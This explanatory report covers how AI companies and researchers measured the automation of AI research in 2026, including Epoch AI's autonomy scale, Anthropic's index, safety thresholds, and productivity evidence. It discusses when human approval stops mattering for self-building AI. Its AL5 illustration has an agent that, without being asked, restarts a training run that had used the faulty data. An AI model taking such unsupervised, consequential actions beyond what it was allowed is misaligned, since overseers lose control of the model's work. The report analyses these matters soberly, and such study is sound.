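Setting the goals can also be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)*, a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they needed to specify only after seeing earlier attempts. Because people still do this work, AlphaEvolve is an example of compounding gains for AI developers.

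### If a person only clicks "approve"

Suppose a company has a system that does everything the systems above leave to people. It picks its own research ideas, designs a successor, trains it and tests it, and the successor then does the same. A person only reads a short summary before each training run and clicks "approve". It isn't obvious whether this system is autonomous.

One reason to think so is that the person who clicks the button contributes no ideas or corrections to the successor's design. If the company replaced the person with a script that always approved, the same successor would appear slightly sooner. It would be odd to say that removing the button gave the system a new ability.

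The case against calling this loop closed is that the person can refuse, and no training run starts until they answer. Chen and colleagues define a loop as closed only if the system applies its improvements without human review, so this one is still open. The wait could also matter more if cycles get shorter. One day adds little to a three-month cycle, but it would take up most of a cycle that otherwise took an hour.

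Refusals can also carry a lot of information. Suppose the person rejects about half of the proposals because they look unpromising, and the system responds to each rejection with a different idea. Ten yes-or-no decisions can distinguish between 1,024 possible paths, so someone with good research judgement could steer the whole project this way without writing anything.

The answer depends on how the person uses the button. If they approve everything, or would refuse only to shut the process down for safety, the system can build its successor autonomously, even though the company requires a person's permission. If they turn down weak ideas or send back faulty successors, the system doesn't meet the condition that no person steers or repairs the process.

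The company could check by looking at what happened after past refusals, or by approving some small training runs automatically and comparing the results. A reviewer who has approved fifty runs in a row has probably added little to the system's capabilities, but the approval button may still be worth keeping because it lets someone stop a later run.

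## Scales and thresholds between assistance and full autonomy

People and AI can divide the work of AI development in many ways, ranging from a coding assistant to a system that needs a person only to click "approve". In 2026 several groups tried to measure where AI development stood in this range. Some of their measures track automation, or how much of the work AI does without help. Others track acceleration, or how much faster AI improves than it used to. A company could score high on one and low on the other. It might speed up a lot with people involved in every task, or automate every task and go no faster because it lacks the chips to run its experiments sooner.

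### Epoch AI's scale

Epoch AI published its list of research tasks with a six-level scale, AL0 to AL5, for rating how much current AI automates each one.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Work much as they did before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
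| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, starting from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The top three levels are the hardest to tell apart, so an example may help. Suppose a company has a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects and filters text for training. One night the pipeline starts throwing away most web pages about mathematics, because a large website has changed how it formats equations and a filter now classifies them as corrupted text.

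At AL3, an engineer sees that the new batch of text is too small and asks an agent to compare it with the last one. The agent finds that most of the missing pages are about mathematics. The engineer suspects the filter and tells the agent to look there. The agent finds the faulty rule and writes a replacement. The engineer tries it on a sample, finds it too lenient and asks for a stricter version, then checks that version and runs the batch again.

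At AL4, the engineer only asks the agent to find out why the batch is small and fix it. The agent traces the problem to the filter, rewrites the rule, tests it, runs the batch again and writes a summary. The engineer reads the summary, notices that some corrupted pages are now getting through and sends the work back. They approve the second version.

At AL5, the agent is already monitoring the pipeline, notices the shortfall, and repairs the filter without being asked. It finds with its own tests that the first repair is too lenient, and corrects it. It also finds out that a training run has used part of the faulty batch, and restarts that run from an earlier saved copy. The engineers might read about it in a log the next morning.

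The agent may write the same code in all three cases. At AL3 the engineer finds the cause of the problem, while at AL4 the agent does. At AL5 the agent also notices that something is wrong and judges whether the repair is good enough.

One good repair isn't enough to rate the task AL5. If the agent handles nineteen out of twenty failures well but lets bad data into an expensive training run on the other, an engineer who can't predict which repair will go wrong has to check all twenty, so the task stays at AL4 even if the engineer rarely finds a mistake.

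A company could also reach AL5 on this task and be far from fully autonomous self-building, because people would still decide what data to collect and what model to train on it. Reaching AL5 on every task would bring the company much closer, but the scale allows "little" human involvement at AL5, which can be enough to steer a project.

Epoch AI's researchers gave the first ratings themselves and describe them as quite subjective. They tried to split any task whose parts AI would probably take over at very different times. They also separated decisions that call for "taste", such as whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI makes them. Separating these tasks makes the list more useful than a single average, because a company could reach AL4 on fifty tasks and still have to wait for people to do the ten that determine what happens next. The researchers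 don't know which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI (the R&D Automation Index), how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute.

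To produce the index, Anthropic sampled its staff and gathered about 15,000 of the tasks they worked on. It grouped these into 542 "nodes" of related work. A Claude model then rated how far AI had automated the work, from AL0 to AL5, and Anthropic compared the model's ratings with ratings from its staff.

On the index, 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at AL5. So when Anthropic says that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its model development, it means that Claude does most of each task while someone supervises and approves the result.

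The AL4 share doesn't show movement between lower levels. If half of Anthropic's work had moved from AL1 to AL3 since February, the share would be the same, though people's jobs would have changed a great deal. Grouping tasks into nodes also hides variation, because an average node covers about 28 tasks and AI might do a few of them entirely alone even if the node as a whole belongs at AL4. The zero at AL5 is therefore better evidence that no substantial area of work runs without people than that no individual task does.

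The judge and the staff gave the same rating 59% of the time. Staff gave the same rating as each other only 35% of the time, which is not very good, since two people picking levels at random would agree about 17% of the time. Many of the disagreements may be between neighbouring levels, but even those can change the headline figure, which depends on the line between AL3 and AL4.

The judge agreed with staff more often than staff agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than people. Suppose three engineers rate a piece of work AL3, AL3 and AL4. A judge that picks AL3 agrees with two of the three engineers (67%), while only one of the three pairs of engineers agrees (33%). A judge that learns to give the typical answer can get a result like this even if the typical answer is wrong.

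Using Claude to judge how much of the work Claude did is also a problem. Chen and colleagues' survey ranks the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, with formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a system's assessment of itself as the least. The survey is about methods of self-improvement rather than company statistics, but the same concern applies. If Claude misses a flaw in its work, a Claude judge may miss it too and conclude that the work needed less help than it did.

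Anthropic's interests could bias the index in either direction. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's argument that the world should consider slowing AI development, but it also brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data, to monitor measurements like this one. Until they report, the index is best treated as an informed estimate from an interested party. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact level, since a consistently generous judge would inflate the figures for both months.

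*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from this rise that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The first prediction requires only that the rise continue. The second is much less certain because the index has recorded no work at AL5, so there is no trend to extend, and the AL4 share could reach 100% with people still approving everything.

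A Chinese team has tried something similar on a much smaller model. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes training a model with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, using agents at every stage from preparing data to deployment. Nine core contributors rated eleven types of task on their own five-level rubric. Operations reached L4, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms stayed at L2. The levels don't correspond exactly to Epoch AI's, and these contributors were also rating their own project. Still, the ratings match Anthropic's account, in which Claude is much better at carrying out work than at choosing its direction.

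### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI measures its progress against two milestones instead of a scale. The first is the "research intern". By OpenAI's definition, people direct this system and give it clearly specified research tasks, and it can complete some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set September 2026 as the target date for this milestone, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. The second is an "automated AI researcher", which OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028.

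The intern milestone describes what a system can do, while Anthropic's index measures how much of a company's work AI does. An intern that can finish a three-day task might be suitable for most of OpenAI's research or only a small part of it. The definition also doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed, or at what cost. Heavy use of agents at OpenAI doesn't settle these questions, since people can use a tool constantly and still have to correct it.

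On Epoch AI's scale, the intern would be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people direct it. It would be at AL3 if a researcher told it which experiment to run and checked each stage, and at AL4 if the researcher described the result they wanted and came back three days later to review it.

The automated AI researcher is a less radical goal than its name suggests. OpenAI wants it to make progress on deep learning and alignment "under human supervision", in a way that allows repeated improvements. This could describe a system at AL4 that takes on much broader projects than the intern, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal without a system that builds itself fully autonomously. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that the company says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that any progress towards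 it should depend on people keeping control.

In November, OpenAI published more measurements and sorted them into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much researchers use agents and how that use compares with the cost of human labour, and the process measures include surveys of researchers. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of these three, only the index directly measures whether OpenAI's models are improving faster.

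### Levels for research papers

Two groups of researchers have tried to classify the very different things that research papers call "self-improvement."

Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers in two ways. They first look at what the system improves:

- In 393 papers, it improves its behaviour while in use, for example by revising answers or rewriting its scaffold.
- In 340, it improves through training, on data or rewards that it helps to generate.
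- In 318, it improves the judges and tests that decide what counts as better.
- In 139, it does AI research, such as proposing hypotheses or discovering algorithms.

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish systems by who validates the improvement. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews every change. With a human "on the loop", software produces the signal that guides improvement, and people audit the outcomes and control what gets deployed. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers are in the middle group, with a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every category, and rarest in papers on AI that does AI research. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential kind to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without review.

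The two questions are useful together because a system can rank high on one and low on the other. A model that corrects its own spelling with nobody checking has a closed loop, but this hardly matters for AI R&D. An agent that proposes new training methods for people to review does far more important work, but its loop is still open.

The survey can't establish how close companies are to closing the loop, because Chen and colleagues can see industrial practice only through what companies publish. They acknowledge that this hides the most about the most advanced work. A single annotator corrected the automatic sorting, and some papers fall between categories. Their classification system also takes each goal as given, so it doesn't record whether a human or an AI has asked if the goal is still worth pursuing, which is a large part of research judgement.

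The second group, 35 Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and elsewhere, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans* in September 2026. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they are interested in recursive self-improvement partly as a way to manage the rising cost of developing AI. They define five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises as follows:

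1. AI carries out upgrades that people have designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what it will learn next.
4. AI decides how to adapt after people have put it to use.
5. AI can redesign the process of improvement itself.

Epoch AI's AL1 to AL5 scale measures how much help a system needs with a task, while the roadmap's levels measure which decisions about its own improvement the system controls. A system could therefore do a Level 1 upgrade at AL5 by carrying out somebody else's design without help.

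The roadmap sorts 491 papers into five levels, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, 18.7% at Levels 3 and 4, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. No company has achieved full autonomy, but Level 5 requires a system to be able to change how it improves, and small systems can do this too. The agents in *Hyperagents*, for example, seem to qualify because they rewrote their own procedure for making changes, though they couldn't train a new model. The roadmap describes sustaining gains from one generation of models to the next as an open problem.

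At Level 5, the roadmap still lets people set objectives, protect the tests from tampering, grant access to resources and veto releases. Under Chen and colleagues' classification, a Level 5 system has a human on the loop if people audit its outcomes before release, so the loop isn't closed. As with the "approve" button, the system could still count as fully autonomous self-building if people used the veto only for safety, not to reject weak successors.

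Some researchers see coding as the clearest route to recursive self-improvement because software can test a change to a program immediately, whereas feedback in robotics or medicine is slow and expensive. This advantage applies to some kinds of AI R&D more than others. A test can quickly show that a training program runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method will still help in a much larger model takes longer and costs far more.

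### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which name capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. In September 2026, The Rundown AI compared how three of them dealt with AI R&D.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July has a threshold based on either automation or acceleration. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it could sharply accelerate development by automating AI research.

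OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places fully automated AI R&D under its "Critical" threshold. One indicator is that the company can sustain a pace at which improvements from one generation of models to the next take a fifth as long as equivalent work did in 2024.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for fully automating a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The threshold measures automation, but speed is part of the reason for it, since the company warns that stronger successors could appear faster than effective defences.

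Anthropic and Google DeepMind are right to include cost in their thresholds. If a model could replace a research team only at a hundred times the team's budget, the company would keep the team and little would change. A sensible definition of fully autonomous self-building similarly limits what counts as "enough compute".

OpenAI's indicator of a fivefold speed-up could be met long before full automation. By Amdahl's law, a company could cut a 100-day development cycle to 20 days with people still doing 10 days of the original work at their old speed, as long as AI did the other 90 days' worth in 10. The people's share might include all the most important decisions. The indicator alone also doesn't show what caused the speed-up, because a company could finish sooner by using many more chips.

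Conversely, a company might automate all of its research and find that progress is only twice as fast, because its experiments still take as long to run. It would meet an automation threshold but miss the fivefold indicator. It makes sense for a framework meant to catch danger early to include both measures. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model, whether people or AI systems do the work. Automation can leave people with less understanding of how a model was developed, even if progress is slow.

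The two companies also plan different responses. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Anthropic plans security research and comprehensive logging of its internal AI development. A company that would have to halt development has a stronger reason to interpret its threshold narrowly, so it matters who decides whether a model has crossed it.

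### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

So far, the question has been most pressing at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR reviewed the argument and thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR's view changed in two ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

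METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

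Whether this crosses an acceleration threshold depends partly on how one analyses the benchmarks. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. A year's progress would take about four months at the high end and about eleven at the low end, which would be only a slight acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may not carry over to messier work.

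System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models to describe their tests and risks, give similar figures. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that one for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smaller line, gave about 1.7. Including recent models that Anthropic uses internally raises the 1.7 figure to about 1.9. These internal models make it harder to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, though Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

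Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's review. After reading the investigation and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable if the central estimate is about right, but readers outside Anthropic can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations had access to that evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply.

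This is all consistent with the zero share at AL5 in Anthropic's index. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has met the acceleration part of its threshold while people still supervise everything. The AL4 share alone probably can't account for a doubling. If AI did 26% of the original work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole cycle would be only about 1.35 times as fast. This is a rough check, because the index counts current tasks and not the time they would once have taken, but it suggests that much of any speed-up comes from tasks at AL2 and AL3, where people are still closely involved.

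Companies could also set limits on the models instead of on the research. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within an agreed limit and still train a model that is much better at AI R&D.

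## What AI companies report about gains from their own tools

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures about how much AI helps their own researchers, and these measure four different things. Inputs are what a company puts into research, such as agents' running time and the cost of their compute. Activity is what people and agents visibly do, such as merging code and starting experiments. Output is the useful work that results, and progress is how much better the company's models become. Merged code is closer to activity than to output, because a team can merge a lot of code that makes no difference, but people often call it "output".

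Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about gains from their own tools concerns inputs and activity, which are the easiest to count. A company could spend ten times as much on agents, merge five times as much code and get twice as much useful work done, yet end up with a model only slightly better than it would have had otherwise.

### Lines of code at Anthropic

Anthropic got its figure of more than 80% by tracing which of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 came from Claude. The company considers the figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not traced to Claude include automatically generated ones that no person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more by also counting scripts and experimental code. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), the company's October filing to go public gave a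 figure of over 90% for September. Claude's share may have risen since May, but the filing may also have counted different code.

The eightfold increase compares the number of lines of code a typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the number in 2024. That number barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The introduction to the same essay compares 2026 with 2021 to 2025 as a whole, which should give a slightly different multiple because the number was already climbing in 2025.

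The two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. It's hard to believe that Anthropic's engineers now write more code by hand than they did then, and one of them told colleagues that they hadn't written any for about five months. More likely, the remainder is mostly generated files and work by Claude that the tracing missed. The calculation is rough, because one figure describes a typical engineer and the other the whole company, but it suggests that no one wrote a good deal of the counted code by hand.

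Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An agent may also write more lines than a person would for the same job.

Claude's share of the code is also hard to convert into a gain. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that even a 90% share is less impressive than it might sound. If Claude writes nine lines in ten, each engineer does the work of ten only if engineers previously spent all their time typing those same lines. An engineer who used to spend 40% of the week writing code, and the rest deciding what to write, testing it and talking to colleagues, would get through the week's work at most 1.7 times as fast if Claude wrote every line instantly.

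### What Anthropic's staff estimate

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them to compare what they produced using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company has doubts about the answers, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

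Staff gave much lower figures the previous summer. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive on average. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, though they didn't all understand the phrase the same way.

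The increase from 1.5 times to 4 times in seven months doesn't give a reliable rate of growth, because the two figures measure different things. The 2025 figure is an average for engineers and researchers together, while the 2026 figure is a median for research teams and compares their output with having no AI at all. Better models probably explain some of the increase, since the best that staff could use in August 2025 were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

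The older survey has the advantage that Anthropic asked what the extra work was. Staff estimated that 27% of what they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. This is about 16% of all their work, and it included documentation, tests, data dashboards and exploratory projects that weren't worth doing by hand. Some of it may have proved valuable, but staff had presumably left it undone because other things mattered more.

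Staff also said that they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task while producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up code they hadn't written. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the engineering organization adopted its coding agent, Claude Code, and took this as rough support for the 50% estimate. The support is fairly weak because pull requests are another measure of activity, and anything else that changed at the company in the same period would also have affected the comparison.

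Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This comes closer to measuring output than a count of lines does, but on these tasks the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. If the engineer accepts a plausible wrong answer, the judge may well record a success. Engineers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to give Claude. A rise of 50 points seems too large for these effects to explain entirely, so Claude almost certainly improved, even if 76% is too high.

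### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, and the total counts all the company's agents, including those started by other agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, much of it in parallel. Until June, agents' total running time had been less than people's working time.

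This figure measures input. An agent that spends eight hours retrying a broken test adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. Agents also work at a different speed from people, so an hour of an agent's time could be worth a week of a researcher's or nothing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked, which is a far bigger claim than OpenAI made.

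OpenAI also reports that the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day, and that researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth. At 250 working days a year, the median comes to about $150,000. These figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. The spending shows that the company thinks agents are worth a lot of compute, which it could otherwise sell or use for training. But it doesn't show how much the agents contribute, and a researcher who uses ten times as much as a colleague may get much less for each dollar.

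OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began keeping track in January 2025. This figure measures activity, and it covers only people who run experiments. OpenAI says the record correlates with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but it doesn't try to separate any effect of Codex from that of its growing compute, which would probably have led to more experiments even without agents.

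On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model as a security measure. In the following week, the compute allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the loss. Researchers apparently had other uses ready for the chips, which suggests that a shortage of chips was already holding up experiments.

OpenAI also has some evidence about output. It uses an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, and this rate generally rose between January and July. The published rates could be too high because they leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may be harder to get right than the rest. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs one short correction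 in a day's work may still save its user most of the day, but only if the user notices when to step in.

Researchers at OpenAI are asking each other for less help. Posts in one of the company's main internal technical support channels have declined, and one team stopped holding the drop-in sessions where researchers used to troubleshoot their experiments. Agents seem to be removing real delays, though nobody has published how long those delays were.

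### How much of this is about progress

The table sorts the main figures by what they measure. It includes the share of work that Claude "leads", from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, because that figure describes who does the work rather than its results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None of the headline figures | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; over $600 of AI a day for the median researcher |
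| Activity | Over 80% of merged code from Claude; 8 times as much code per engineer; 26% of work led by Claude | Record number of experiments per researcher; fewer requests for help |
| Output | Staff estimate of 4 times as much; 76% success on open-ended tasks | Rising success rates on researchers' tasks |
| Progress | Faster growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index | A version of the same index |

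The companies have few measures of progress partly because progress is slow to measure. METR (2026) points out that a company can observe a gain in capabilities only once it has a model that shows the gain. To say how much of the gain came from AI, the company must also estimate how much came from human researchers and from extra training compute. It can count lines of code every day without making any such estimates.

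As a test, Anthropic has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are good evidence that Claude has become better at this kind of work, but Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the code was to begin with.

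AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a much smaller gain, but Google measured it in the training of an actual model instead of relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. Elon Musk gave no comparable figure in his remark about automation at xAI.

### Developers who thought they were faster

A randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 is still the main reason to be wary of asking people how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it was saving them around a fifth of their time.

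The slowdown METR measured is out of date, because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025 and METR thinks developers were likely getting more of a speed-up by early 2026. The trial is now more useful as evidence of how badly people judge their own speed. Anthropic replied in its 2025 survey that the conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large and very familiar codebases, were ones in which its own staff tended not to delegate to Claude. That is a fair reason to expect better results at Anthropic, but not much reason to think its staff are better at estimating them.

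METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on their tasks and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slight slowdown. Posts soon appeared online announcing an 18% boost to productivity. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this.

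METR considers the new data unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably added to the reluctance. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out those tasks excludes the largest savings, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

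The follow-up therefore rules out very little. It is consistent with a modest gain on ordinary tasks and a large one on the tasks that developers withheld from the study. An experiment at Anthropic or OpenAI would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because it would have to take agents away from people who have organized their work around them.

### More work or more valuable work

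Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be honest. For example, a researcher who used to spend a 40-hour week preparing experiments might now prepare the same number in 25 hours. She can't run more because the chips are busy, so she spends the other 15 hours building dashboards and tidying old code, which would have taken 75 hours by hand. Her week's work would once have taken 115 hours, so she could say that she is almost three times as fast, but she is only 1.6 times as fast at preparing experiments. If the dashboards and tidying are worth only as much to her team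 as 10 more hours of the old work, the value of her week has risen by a quarter.

Anthropic's March poll tried to exclude work that people do only because they have AI by asking just about projects they would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that staff answering Anthropic's surveys may still think of everything they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers. It recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or researchers who study productivity.

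METR's own survey has serious weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have been more realistic than the other groups, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

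The change in the answers over time may be more informative than their level. Asked the same question about each date, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents thought AI was helping them more each year, but they didn't expect explosive growth in the gains. However, the 2025 figure comes from memory, and people who feel much faster now may remember themselves as slower than they were.

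Staff surveys are also poor evidence when they support a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the survey offered little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

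### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares how much code developers write with what they eventually ship. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is built. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compares what the two did next. It includes three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

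Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and made 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes in which programmers save their work. But they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck in the later stages, when someone has to review changes and prepare them for release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's work and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At 1 or above, unlimited AI could raise output without limit.

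It's easier to see what 0.25 means with a simple case. Let *A* be the amount of work that AI supplies to one stage of a project and *H* the amount of human effort, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Then

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Output also starts at 1. If the AI's work doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the AI's work becomes unlimited, output rises by 26%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling, and after that the project needs more human effort or an AI that can take over the human part. The equal weights are only an illustration, and Demirer and colleagues' model has several such stages in a row.

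A count of releases could understate the gain, since each release might contain more features or fewer bugs than before. The three economists looked at four large app marketplaces to see whether people were using more software. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

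These ratios don't apply directly to an AI company, because the study leaves out software that companies use only internally, which includes most research code. Anthropic's researchers don't need to find customers for an experiment, and they can use a rough script as soon as it runs. But someone must also run their code on scarce chips and find that it makes a model better, a step that an ordinary app doesn't have. The study is still a strong reason not to assume that eight times as much code means anything close to eight times as much research.

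### How large a gain the evidence supports

The companies' own caveats are consistent with the outside research. OpenAI says that counts of code and experiments are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that the tasks agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes agents that write code and run experiments while people set the priorities, and describes the future pace as uncertain.

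Anthropic's fourfold estimate is the best starting point because it is at least about output. One way to correct it is to assume that staff were really describing speed. In METR's survey, the gain in value was between about half and two-thirds of the gain in speed, and the same ratio would reduce 4 times to between 1.9 and 2.7. Another way is to assume that staff overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points, as the developers in METR's trial did. Working 4 times as fast saves 75% of the time, so the true saving would be 35%, which means working about 1.5 times as fast. This is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, though both figures involve a lot of guesswork.

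Neither correction is exact, and both or neither may apply. A reasonable reading is that by March 2026 AI let Anthropic's researchers do between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much useful work as they could have done without it. That would be an enormous gain compared with most new tools, but it is well below what most people would infer from the figures for code. It may also be out of date, because both companies have released stronger models since.

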